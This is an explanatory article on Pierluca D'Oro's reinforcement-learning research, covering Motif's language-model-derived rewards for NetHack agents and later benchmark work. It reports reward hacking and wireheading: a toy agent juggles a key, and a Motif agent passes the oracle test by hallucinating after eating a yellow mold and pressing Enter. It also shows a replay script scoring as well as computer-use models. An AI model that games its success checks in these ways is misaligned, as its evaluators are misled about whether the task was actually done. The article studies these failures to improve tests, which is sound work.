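# Pierluca D'Oro on wireheading and misalignment in agents rewarded by language-model feedback

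## Who Pierluca D'Oro is and what he studied before language-model rewards

Pierluca D'Oro is an Italian researcher in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In 2023 he and Martin Klissarov led the work on Motif, a method that turns a language model's preferences into a reward for an agent playing the computer game NetHack. One Motif agent passed a test for finding a certain character without finding it. In an October 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, D'Oro used the case to warn that two rewards that each produce good behaviour can produce bad behaviour when combined. Before Motif, he mainly studied how an agent can learn well from little experience.

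D'Oro is from Catania, Sicily, according to his page *About me*. He worked on generative models with Concetto Spampinato at the university there, took a master's degree at Politecnico di Milano under Marcello Restelli, and interned at NNAISENSE, a company in Lugano. He then began a doctorate at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, under Pierre-Luc Bacon and Marc Bellemare. He is still listed as a PhD student on that page, but it is out of date. According to AI Engineer's *Pierluca D'Oro*, a speaker biography for a 2026 conference, he has since finished the doctorate, spent more than three years at Meta, and founded Programma Labs, which builds infrastructure for human oversight of AI-generated software.

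### Agents, rewards and how rewards go wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward, normally the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

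Suppose an agent is in a room with a locked door and a key on the floor. Its observation is a picture of the room, and it can walk and pick up, drop or use objects. The designers want the door open, so the environment gives a reward of 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step. This task reward, which researchers often call extrinsic, is sparse because nearly every step earns nothing. An agent that starts out moving at random gets no sign that picking up the key helped until it happens to use the key on the door, and in a large room that may never happen.

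The designers can help by adding an intrinsic reward, an extra reward meant to guide learning, such as 0.1 each time the agent picks up the key. The agent now learns quickly to fetch the key, but it may also learn to drop it and pick it up again. In an episode of 200 steps, it can do this about a hundred times and earn 10 (ignoring discounting), ten times the reward for opening the door. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. The agent has not malfunctioned, because repeatedly picking up the key does earn more reward than opening the door.

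Wireheading is reward hacking in which the agent alters the signal or sensor that the designers use to compute the reward. Suppose a camera watches the door, and a program gives a reward of 1 whenever the image shows the door open. An agent that hangs a picture of an open door in front of the lens corrupts the measurement and collects the reward while the door stays shut. The juggling agent was not wireheading, because it really did pick up the key each time, and the designers' mistake was to reward that.

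### Learning a model for the sake of the policy

In his early papers, D'Oro assumed the reward was correct and looked for ways for agents to learn from fewer interactions. One way is model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent records what happens when it acts, fits a model of the environment to that record, and uses the model to improve its policy. Researchers usually fit this model by maximum likelihood, which makes it as accurate as possible on average over the recorded steps. If the model is too simple to capture everything, this can waste its capacity on parts of the environment that don't affect the agent's choices.

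In *Gradient-Aware Model-based Policy Search* (2019, published at the AAAI conference in 2020), D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues proposed fitting the model specifically for estimating the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. The estimate requires the situations that the agent meets and the value of each action in them, meaning the discounted reward that the agent can expect to follow. The researchers took the situations from real recorded trajectories and used the learned model only for the values. They then proved an upper bound on how far errors in the model can distort the gradient. In that bound, errors matter most in situations that the agent is likely to reach after a point where its policy still has room to change.

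From the bound they derived a weight for each recorded step t:

ωₜ = γᵗ · ρₜ · (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₜ)

The factor γᵗ discounts later steps. The factor ρₜ is the probability of the trajectory so far under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data, so steps the agent would no longer take get little weight. Each g measures how strongly the probability of the chosen action responds to changes in the policy's parameters. The algorithm fits the model with these weights, estimates values by averaging over simulated trajectories, moves the policy a step along the gradient, and repeats without collecting new data.

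The clearest test of the idea used a 5×5 grid with an upper and a lower area. Movement commands have opposite effects in the two areas, and an agent that enters the lower one cannot go back. The initial policy was random in the upper area and deterministic in the lower, so only its behavior in the upper area could be improved. The model was deliberately crude. It took only the action as input, not the agent's position, so it could be accurate in only one area at a time. Maximum likelihood weights steps by how often the agent visited them, whereas the new weights, computed on 1,000 trajectories, gave no importance to steps where the policy could not improve. The resulting policies did better than those from a maximum-likelihood model and two model-free methods at every amount of data tried, although all of them did poorly when data were very scarce. The method also performed best in a minigolf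 simulation with 50 recorded trajectories and on a simulated swimming robot with 100.

On his publications page, D'Oro recalls finding at NNAISENSE that the ideas of his master's thesis carried over to actor-critic methods. In these methods, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. When the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, and the actor is deterministic, the actor learns only from the slope of the critic's estimate, which is how the value would change if the action were slightly different. Standard training corrects only the value, so a critic can be almost right about the value everywhere and still be badly wrong about the slope, because small errors that vary quickly between similar actions can change the slope a lot.

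D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, therefore trained the slope directly, with an algorithm called MAGE. The starting point is the temporal-difference error,

δ = r(s, a) + γQ(s′, π(s′)) − Q(s, a),

where Q is the critic, π the policy, a the action taken in state s, and s′ the state that follows. It is the gap between the critic's estimate now and the reward plus its discounted estimate one step later. Standard training shrinks δ. MAGE shrinks ‖∇ₐδ‖ + λ|δ|: the size of the slope of δ with respect to the action, plus a small multiple (λ = 0.2) of the ordinary error. The second term is there because minimising the slope alone led to degenerate solutions in early trials, for reasons that D'Oro and Jaśkowski could not identify. Since the next state depends on the action, the slope can be computed only with a model of the environment that one can differentiate, and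 for this they trained an ensemble of eight networks.

Over the first 100,000 steps, MAGE learned at least as fast as all three rival algorithms on every simulated control task they tried. On a pendulum task where they could calculate the true slope, MAGE's critic learned to predict it, while the conventionally trained critic failed completely. They acknowledged the puzzle that conventional critics still produce reasonably good policies even when their slopes are very wrong. MAGE also took about twice as long to train as the comparable model-based method.

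D'Oro returned to gradients and learned models in 2024, after Motif. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Ma, Ni and colleagues, 2024), to which he and Michel Ma contributed equally, studies agents that simulate far into the future with a learned world model and trace the reward back through the simulation to their actions. An ordinary world model predicts each state from states it has already predicted. To connect a reward at step 100 with an action at step 1, the gradient has to pass back through the model about a hundred times, and each pass can multiply it. If every pass doubles the gradient, a hundred passes multiply it by roughly 10³⁰, and learning breaks down.

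Ma and colleagues showed that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, do not solve this problem when they also take their own predicted states as input. Transformers can link distant points in a sequence directly, but the long gradient paths through the predicted states remain. Their alternative, an Actions World Model, predicts a future state from only the initial state and the list of actions, so the gradient runs from reward to action through a single application of the network. Over a horizon of H steps, the worst-case gradient grows exponentially in H for the ordinary transformer model, but at most in proportion to H³ for an Actions World Model made of a self-attention layer, the core component of a transformer. On eight control tasks, the transformer version of the Actions World Model was the only world model that stayed reliable as episodes grew longer, while the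 others became unreliable beyond 100 steps. The theory covers only deterministic environments, and the tasks had few dimensions.

### Overfitting early experience

Between the papers on models, D'Oro worked on a problem that arises even when an agent has good data and a correct reward. Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Early steps have been in the buffer longest, so the agent trains on them more than on recent ones. D'Oro was one of three equal first authors on *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022), which argued that agents overfit this early experience and then fail to learn from what comes later.

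They first tested an extreme case of the effect. They had a standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), collect 100 data points on a task in which a simulated four-legged robot must run, updated it 100,000 times on those points alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. To test whether damaged agents fail because they gather useless data, they took an agent that was failing because of too many updates per step and gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised copy. The copy learned quickly, which showed that the data was good enough but the failing network could not make use of it.

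The remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the agent's network to random values while keeping the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues reset the final layer of SPR, an agent for Atari games, every 20,000 steps, and all of SAC's networks every 200,000. Performance drops after each reset but usually recovers within a few thousand steps, often to a higher level than before. With resets, SPR's score rose from 0.380 to 0.478 on a benchmark of 26 Atari games, and SAC's rose from 501 to 656 on a suite of simulated robot tasks. These scores are averages of the middle half of the results. Resets made little difference on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset as well seriously harmed performance.

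One of their cases involved sparse rewards. An agent on a balancing task made no progress, but when the researchers checked its buffer, they found that it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. The problem was therefore in learning rather than exploration, and resets fixed it.

Resets have held up better than the idea that they work by correcting early overfitting. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a shift from that explanation towards causes that researchers can measure inside the network, such as neurons that stop responding and weights that grow too large. Resets could help under either explanation, so their success does not show which is correct.

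Resets also made it possible to use more computation in place of more data. The replay ratio is the number of updates an agent's network receives per step in the environment. Raising it helps the agent learn more from each step, up to a point. In *AltNet* (2025), SAC without resets improved as the ratio rose from 1 to 8, but did much worse at 32. Nikishin and colleagues had already found that resets more than doubled SAC's performance at 32.

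D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues built on that finding in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2023. They explained on their poster that networks lose the ability to learn as updates accumulate, and that a high replay ratio uses up that ability before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore tied resets to the number of updates. The software library nnabla-rl includes a version of their SAC agent that resets by default after every 2.56 million updates, which is every 2.56 million steps at a replay ratio of 1 and every 80,000 steps at a ratio of 32.

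With this schedule they trained agents with about ten times as many updates as usual and significantly improved results on both the Atari and the robot benchmarks. In a thread about the paper, D'Oro (2023) gave the figure as four times the updates of similar methods and described the ratio as a knob to turn up when data are hard to collect and down when computation is limited. He added that an agent can do some of its updates on stored data alone, but not too many, and that even a small amount of fresh experience matters. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) later reported a new best in continuous control, with D'Oro's agent among the baselines, and the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes a method that reaches a ratio of 5 without resets.

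### The turn to language models

In early summer 2023, a wave of papers applied large language models to sequential decision-making. In the notes on his publications page, D'Oro writes that this caused him "both excitement and confusion", and that he wanted to know whether there was anything really interesting behind the hype. When Klissarov arrived at Meta as an intern, the two spent many days listing ways a language model could help an agent make decisions. D'Oro became fairly convinced that the most promising way was to extract a reward function from the model.

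## How to build a reward from a language model's preferences

Klissarov and D'Oro tried their idea on NetHack, a computer game from 1987 in which a character explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. To win, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it out. The dungeon is different in every game, and a player whose character dies must start over. Winning takes people 10,000 to 100,000 turns, and in April 2026 Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues wrote in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that they knew of no AI agent that had won.

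Researchers train agents on the game through the NetHack Learning Environment, which provides a set of tasks, each with its own reward. In the score task, the agent receives the points the game awards for events such as killing a monster or reaching a new level. The other tasks used with Motif have sparse rewards. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a certain level, or for finding a character called the oracle, and nothing until then.

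On 10% to 20% of screens, the game also shows a short text message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "It's solid stone." Motif builds its reward from these messages alone.

### From pairs of messages to a reward

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2, which could describe the rules and aims of NetHack well but could not play it. When they let a language model choose the actions, the agent made no progress, so they used Llama 2 only as a judge. They explain in Mila's blog post about the work, also titled *Motif*, that evaluating is often easier than generating. Researchers call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

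To collect messages, they trained a standard agent on the game score for a billion steps and saved 100 games after every 100 million steps, so the data included both weak and stronger play. They repeated this in ten independent training runs with different random seeds. From about 10 million observations they drew 500,000 random pairs and asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 which message in each pair was better. The prompt told the model to prefer play that raises the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. The model first wrote out background on NetHack and analysed the two messages, then answered 1, 2 or none. If they could not find a valid answer in its text, they asked once more and dropped the pair if that also failed.

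The judgements were useful but noisy. In one published answer, Llama 2 compared two messages, one about a helmet and a staircase and the other reading "It's solid stone." It sensibly chose the first, but partly because the staircase, which led up, might lead deeper into the dungeon. Collecting the judgements also took a fair amount of computing time. In the notes to their code, Klissarov and colleagues estimate about 72 GPU hours for every 100,000 pairs, which makes about 360 for the full set.

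In the second phase, they trained a reward model, a small network that reads a message m and gives it a score r(m). The scores have to fit the preferences, so the researchers turned the scores of two messages, a and b, into a probability that a is the better one:

P(a better than b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for a single pair is the negative log of the probability the formula gives to Llama 2's answer. Suppose "The door opens." scores 1 and "It's solid stone." scores 0. The formula then gives the door message a probability of e/(e + 1), or 0.73. If Llama 2 chose that message, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training reduces it by raising the door message's score and lowering the stone message's. At scores of 2 and −1, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If Llama 2 chose neither message, the loss is the average of the losses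 for the two possible choices, and it is smallest when both messages have the same score.

Only the difference between scores affects the probability, so scores of 101 and 100 would fit the data as well as 1 and 0. The researchers therefore rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before giving them to an agent. They also made two further changes. Messages that score below the median earn nothing, and for the others the intrinsic reward is

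r_int(m) = r(m) / N(m)³,

where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared so far in the current game.

The cut-off at the median removes some of the noise from Llama 2's mistakes, but it also loses information, because a very bad event and a dull one both earn zero. Klissarov and colleagues varied the cut-off on the score task and found that it made little difference.

The count was essential, because without it Motif's agents got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about weapons and armour, which are useful to a human player, but the agents had no actions for using such objects and kept going after them anyway. With the count, a message earns its full reward the first time, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third, so the total stays below about 1.2 times the first reward however often the message appears. The agent in the earlier example, which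 kept dropping and picking up its key, would earn 0.12 from a hundred pick-ups instead of 10.

In the third phase, the agent learns to play with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small, cautious steps. Its total reward at each step is

R = α₁ · r_int + α₂ · r_task.

The intrinsic weight α₁ was always 0.1. The task weight α₂ was 0.1 on the score task and 10 on the sparse-reward tasks, where reaching the goal gave a weighted reward of 500. A new message two standard deviations above the mean gave 0.2, so the intrinsic reward could guide the agent toward the goal but was tiny compared with the reward for reaching it. In some experiments the researchers set α₂ to zero and trained on the intrinsic reward alone. They also fixed the action for eating, which had not worked on most of the items an agent carries.

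Motif's results on the score task held up when the researchers cut its dataset to about 100,000 pairs, and collapsed only when they cut it to a few tens of thousands. Larger versions of Llama 2 produced more successful agents on the task of reaching the third dungeon level.

### What the reward favours

To see what they had built, the researchers ranked messages from data they had held back during training. Near the top were "The door opens." and "You find a hidden door.", along with messages about moving a boulder, going down stairs and killing various small monsters. Two others asked whether to eat a corpse, such as "There is a sewer rat corpse here; eat it?" NetHack shows this question when a player standing over a corpse tries to eat, so an agent can earn the reward just by starting a meal. (Eating a corpse is also a step in the trick by which a Motif agent later passed the oracle test.)

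The bottom of the list included kicking a kitten, attacking a peaceful character and collapsing under a heavy load. Some rankings made little sense. "It's a wall" was among the top-ranked messages, while the harmless act of swapping places with one's kitten was near the bottom. Klissarov and colleagues also noticed a general bias towards longer messages.

Opening a door achieves nothing in itself, but it ranks high because there may be something useful behind the door. The researchers call rewards for such actions anticipatory. Motif rewards the agent as soon as the door opens, whereas an ordinary novelty bonus comes only when the agent reaches something new, and the agent must then work out which earlier action made that possible. Motif's reward therefore resembles a value estimate, which also counts what is likely to follow. It makes learning much easier because it comes right after the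 action that deserves it. The drawback is that the agent keeps the reward even if the room turns out to be empty.

### How Motif's agents played

On the score task, Klissarov and colleagues compared Motif with an agent trained on the score alone and with one that also received a bonus from random network distillation (RND), which rewards unfamiliar observations. They ran each method with ten seeds. Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both rewards did better still. A version that rewarded every message equally, without using a language model, was not competitive.

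Surprisingly, the agent trained only on the intrinsic reward scored higher than the agent trained on the game score. The score-trained agent rushed downwards, because each new level brings points and gold, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent with the intrinsic reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. The agent trained on both rewards became a competent fighter before going down, and it died sooner but collected more gold and points.

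However, the intrinsic reward depended partly on the score, because the researchers prompted Llama 2 to favour play that raises the score and took the messages from agents trained to raise it. When they removed the hints from the prompt, agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone still played well, but the hints clearly helped. The result is good evidence that a reward can be easier to learn from than the score it stands in for, but weaker evidence that a language model can supply a good goal unaided.

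On the sparse tasks, Motif learned faster than RND to reach the second level but ended with a lower success rate. It made progress towards the third and fourth levels, which agents trained on the task reward alone or with RND never reached.

The researchers also looked at how agents treated the pet that accompanies the player from the start. Killing it earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points. Agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time, and agents trained on the intrinsic reward 33.4% of the time. Klissarov and colleagues present this as a sign that the reward captures human intuitions. However, the second figure has a spread of about 25 percentage points, so some runs killed their pets far less often than others. And since messages about hurting the pet mostly ranked below the cut-off, the agents probably spared it because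 they had no reason to kill it, not because they were penalized for hurting it.

Changing a sentence or two in the prompt was enough to change how an agent played. With five seeds each, the researchers trained three agents and compared them with one whose prompt gave no hints:

| Prompt favours | Change in the matching behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
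| Going down the dungeon | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Fighting monsters | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

The prompt for fighting also moved "Really attack the little dog?" sharply up the ranking, so the preference for kindness to pets depended on the default prompt.

### MaestroMotif: one reward for each skill

A single reward works less well when a task has several stages that call for different behaviour. For example, an agent that must visit a side branch and then return to the main dungeon has to go down at one point and up at another. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), which D'Oro co-supervised and which appeared at ICLR in 2025, split such tasks into skills and gave each skill its own reward.

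The researchers described five skills in plain language. The Discoverer explores the current level, the Descender and the Ascender look for stairs down and up, the Merchant trades with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to check whether items are cursed. For each skill, Llama 3.1 70B compared pairs of observations using the skill's description, and the researchers fitted a reward model as in Motif. Messages alone did not contain enough information to distinguish the skills, so they added the character's dungeon and experience levels and how these had changed over the past 100 steps. Without these statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of its full level. They also made the cut-off much stricter, at the 85th percentile for most skills and the 95th for the Discoverer.

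A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote Python code that determines when each skill may start, when it must stop and which one runs next. During training, this code alternated between exploring, going down and going up, and switched to trading or using altars when the chance arose. The agent learned all five skills in the same games, using one network that receives the current skill as an extra input. It learned the easy skills first, then used them to reach the shops and altars where it could practise the others. When the researchers trained each skill in separate games, most of the skills failed to develop.

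For a new task, the user describes the goal in words and the larger model writes new code that chooses among the finished skills. It also writes a test for its code and revises the code up to three times. The agent needs no further training.

The researchers tested this on three kinds of task. In the first, the agent had to reach a place: the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that starts on level 2, 3 or 4; Minetown, further down that branch; or the Delphi, the oracle's home on levels 5 to 9 of the main dungeon. In the second, it had to trade in shops, learn the prices of items or check them for curses. The third kind combined several goals:

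- **Golden Exit:** move between the first three levels until the agent has 20 gold pieces and 25 kills, then quit the game.
- **Level Up & Sell:** stay on the first level until reaching experience level 4, then sell an item and survive 300 more steps.
- **Discovery Hunger:** find the Mines, eat there after getting hungry, then reach the Delphi.

The table gives success rates as percentages and average counts for the shop and altar tasks, over nine runs of MaestroMotif. The rival methods were Motif with a separate reward for each task, a reward based on how closely an observation's text resembles the task description, ordinary training on the task reward plus the game score, and Llama choosing the actions itself.

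| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Text similarity | Task reward + score | Llama as player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shop transactions | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Prices learned | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Golden Exit | 24.8% | 0% | 0% | not reported | 0% |
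| Level Up & Sell | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | not reported | 0% |
| Discovery Hunger | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | not reported | 0% |

MaestroMotif did best on every task, although its rivals (apart from Llama as player) had trained for several GPU-days on each one. People who knew the game had chosen useful skills for it. To check whether that knowledge alone explained the gap, the researchers put the same information into the prompts for Motif and for Llama as player, and neither improved noticeably. The division into skills therefore seems to matter, but people still have to choose the skills, and the agent can only do what some combination of them allows.

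Klissarov and colleagues report no reward hacking by these agents, but they warn that a high game score is a poor sign of progress, because an agent can get one by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters. They also replaced the oracle task with reaching the Delphi, explaining that a player has to pass through the Delphi to win but never has to deal with the oracle. The change also removes the test that a Motif agent had passed by hallucinating.

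### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a varied collection of messages before training starts, and its makers got theirs from agents trained on the game score. A new environment without a score may have no such collection. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) introduced ONI, a system that doesn't need messages collected in advance. Two of D'Oro's co-authors on Motif worked on ONI, though he did not.

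In ONI, the agent starts playing at once, and a separate computer running Llama 3.1 8B labels the messages it receives as they come in. The language model is far too slow to label them all; over two billion steps, or about 20 hours, it labelled roughly 810,000. The simplest version of ONI stores each label, helpful or unhelpful, in a table and gives a reward when a message labelled helpful appears again. A second version trains a network on those labels so it can also judge new messages, and a third compares pairs of messages, as Motif does.

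With five seeds per method, the second version matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but did somewhat worse on the oracle task. Comparing pairs brought no clear gain over simple labels, perhaps because agents see only a small share of NetHack's messages early in the game. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, the network still worked but the table failed. They kept Motif's division by the cubed count, and one of their comparison methods never succeeded on any of three tasks without it.

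Zheng and colleagues knew that agents could pass the oracle task by reward hacking but kept the task "for completeness". They do not report whether their own agents hacked the reward, so their success rates on that task may include agents that never found the oracle.

### Letting the agent choose the mixture

Motif's designers set the weights α₁ and α₂ by hand and kept them fixed throughout training. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, which D'Oro co-authored, Matthews and colleagues let the agent change its reward weights as it plays. They used no language model and wrote five rewards by hand, which the agent gets for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience.

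A controller gives each of the five rewards one of three weights, for 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations. It also decides how long to keep those weights, from 1 to 128 steps. A second policy chooses actions to maximise the weighted sum. For instance, the controller can put all the weight on revealing the map while the character explores, and add weight to eating when the character gets hungry. The controller learns only from the map reward. The researchers wanted mixtures because combining even two rewards can produce behaviour that neither produces alone, a property that worried D'Oro in 2023.

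Matthews and colleagues trained for 40 billion steps with five seeds. The method learned slowly at first, overtook the other methods after about 5 billion steps and ended with the best results. It was the only one whose agents regularly reached both the Gnomish Mines and the oracle's level. Adding rewards generally helped it, while an earlier method that could use only one reward at a time got worse. Changing the controller's time horizon made little difference, so they attribute the gains to better exploration rather than long-term planning.

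They chose the map reward because they consider the game score "easily gameable". An agent can earn points forever on the first level, but each level's map is finite, so the agent has to move to another level to reveal more. They report no reward hacking by their own agents.

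## How agents passed the test without doing the task

In the oracle task, an agent starts on the first level of the dungeon and must stand beside the oracle, who lives between the fifth and ninth levels. On the way it has to find several staircases and survive increasingly dangerous monsters. According to Klissarov and colleagues, no earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

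D'Oro's LessWrong post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* reports that an agent trained on the task reward alone never found the oracle and learned nothing. An agent trained on Motif's intrinsic reward alone played sensibly but also never found the oracle. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards passed the test about 30% of the time.

They then watched the successful agent play, and found that it almost never went past the first level.

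### How the agent found an oracle on the first level

The agent ran in circles for thousands of steps until a yellow mold appeared. Yellow molds are rare monsters that cannot move, and NetHack Wiki's *Yellow mold* says their corpses are poisonous and cause hallucination. The agent killed the mold and ate the corpse at once.

The hallucination lasts 200 turns, according to NetHack Wiki's *Hallucination*. During those turns, the game draws every monster as a different, random one and changes the picture whenever it updates the screen, so a newt may look like a yeti and then a dragon. The agent normally attacked monsters that came near, but while hallucinating it stood next to one without attacking. Eventually the monster looked like the oracle, and the environment marked the task as solved.

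The trick worked because an agent passes the success check whenever one of the cells around it contains the oracle's glyph. Glyphs are the numbers the environment uses to describe the map to the agent, arranged in a grid of 21 by 79. MiniHack's *Observation Spaces*, the documentation of a related toolkit, explains that each glyph stands for one particular kind of thing. On a text screen the oracle appears as @, like every other human in the game, but she has her own glyph.

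The map records what the character sees, which normally matches what is there but can differ during a hallucination. The game's records still list the newt as a newt, and if the player kills it and steps onto its square, the game identifies the corpse correctly. But the check uses only the map, which shows an oracle.

D'Oro calls this wireheading. This case is like the earlier example of the picture hung in front of the camera, except that the NetHack agent could not choose the picture and had to wait for the right one.

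### The objection from a NetHack player

A reader of the post called quiet_NaN doubted that the trick could work as D'Oro had described it. NetHack has about 385 types of monster, so a hallucinated monster has roughly a 1 in 385 chance of looking like the oracle on any given turn. The chance that it does so at least once in n turns is

1 − (384/385)ⁿ.

This reaches 30% when n is 137. The agent would have to spend 137 of its 200 turns of hallucination beside a monster without fighting back, which a beginner's character is unlikely to survive. A pet would not attack, but pets move away and are faster than the player. The reader wondered whether the check accepted any @, a symbol shared by about 80 monsters. If so, the agent could have passed more easily by standing next to a shopkeeper on the second or third level.

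One of Motif's two lead authors re-examined the agent's behaviour and the task's code, and replied that the check does look for the oracle specifically and that quiet_NaN was right that the agent could not survive that long beside a monster. The post had left out the Enter key. Pressing it changes the hallucinated appearance without using game time, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. The agent could stand next to a monster and press Enter until the monster looked like the oracle. This fits the wiki's description that appearances change even if the player starts an action and then cancels it.

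If the agent uses the Enter key, n in the formula is the number of key presses instead of turns. The oracle appears after 385 presses on average, and the chance of seeing her within 1,000 presses is 93%. An agent that is hallucinating beside a monster is therefore almost sure to pass if it keeps pressing. Most failures probably happen earlier, while the agent is waiting for a yellow mold. It can't wait indefinitely because, as quiet_NaN also pointed out, a character that stays on the first level eventually starves.

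Both the paper and the post described an agent that avoids fighting and relies on luck to survive. The researchers worked out most of the trick by watching the agent, but they missed the step that made it practical until a reader did the arithmetic.

Another reader asked whether the language model had come up with the idea of hallucinating. A commenter who had talked to one of the authors said no, the agent had found the strategy through reinforcement learning. Motif's design supports this answer, because Llama 2 gave all its feedback before the agent began to train.

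The intrinsic reward may still have helped the agent find the trick by accident. Motif rewarded starting a meal, so the agent had a reason to eat corpses and would sometimes have eaten a yellow mold's. Motif's data also includes "Everything looks SO boring now", the message that marks the end of a hallucination, so some of the agents that supplied the messages had hallucinated too. That message ranked too low to earn any reward.

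### The same task without hallucination

Klissarov and colleagues also tested whether Motif could solve the task as intended, using a version called oracle-sober in which standing beside the oracle counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still succeeded, though less often than on the original task. Agents trained on the intrinsic reward alone did slightly better than the rival methods. Motif could therefore teach an agent to actually reach the oracle, but on the original task the agent had found an easier way to get the same reward.

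The researchers call the new version "un-hackable", but they ruled out only the hack they knew about. A more general remedy would be to check the game's own records to see which monster is next to the agent. Requiring the agent to be on level five or deeper would have helped less, because an agent that got that far could still hallucinate the oracle there.

The original check also makes another of their results hard to interpret. They found that agents passed the oracle task much more consistently when the rewards came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 than from the 13- or 7-billion-parameter versions. They present this as a benefit of larger models. But the agent they watched passed by hallucinating, so a higher success rate may only mean that an agent is better at passing that way.

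### A script that never looks at the screen

At Meta, D'Oro returned to the problem of unreliable tests, this time for computer-use agents, which are AI models that operate a computer or phone by looking at the screen and then clicking, tapping and typing. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded the actions of a leading model of the time on each task where it succeeded. They then wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeats those actions without reading the screen.

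They ran it on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks, and on two phone benchmarks, MobileWorld and their own DigiWorld, which varies the starting conditions.

| Benchmark | Model that supplied the recordings | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

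The script led by only about two tasks on OSWorld, which is effectively a tie, but it was clearly ahead on MobileWorld. The researchers left out 105 of MobileWorld's tasks: 40 needed outside services they could not access, 57 relied on servers that were unstable on their machines, and 8 failed for every model because of a fault in the app. The MobileWorld scores are therefore not comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

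The script does well because OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task in the same state every time. If the environment is also deterministic, meaning that the same actions always have the same effects, a sequence that worked once will work again.

D'Oro and colleagues used this to criticise a common measure called pass@k, the probability that an agent solves a task at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

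pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A replay script built from the same k attempts works only if at least one of them succeeded, in which case it has a recording that always works. Its chance of success is therefore also 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The same holds for the average over all the tasks in a benchmark.

With p = 0.5 and k = 3, the model succeeds half the time on a single attempt, but pass@3 and the script's expected success rate are both 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If the model fails nine times out of ten, a script with 20 attempts to record succeeds about 88% of the time. As long as the model has some chance of solving every task, enough attempts will bring the script's success rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

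Researchers introduced pass@k for models that write code, where it makes more sense than it does for computer use. A programmer can run several candidate programs in isolation, keep one that passes the tests and discard the rest. If an agent sends money to the wrong person on its first attempt, succeeding on the third does not undo the transfer. D'Oro and colleagues argue that for computer use the important figure is how often a single attempt succeeds.

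### Five principles for a better benchmark

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for these environments, which they abbreviate as PRISM:

- **Privileged verification:** the test checks the environment's internal state to see whether the agent has completed the task, as far as possible.
- **Realistic environments:** the applications look and work like real ones.
- **Integrity-checked configurations:** software confirms that every version of a task is possible, is consistent with its data and is not already solved at the start.
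- **Sandboxed execution:** the environment depends on no outside services and can return to any chosen starting state.
- **Multifactorial variability:** several features of the environment vary independently, such as its data, appearance and starting screen.

None of the ten existing benchmarks they assessed met all five requirements. OSWorld and MobileWorld check the internal state but don't vary their tasks. DigiData-Bench, which D'Oro had helped build, met only the realism requirement.

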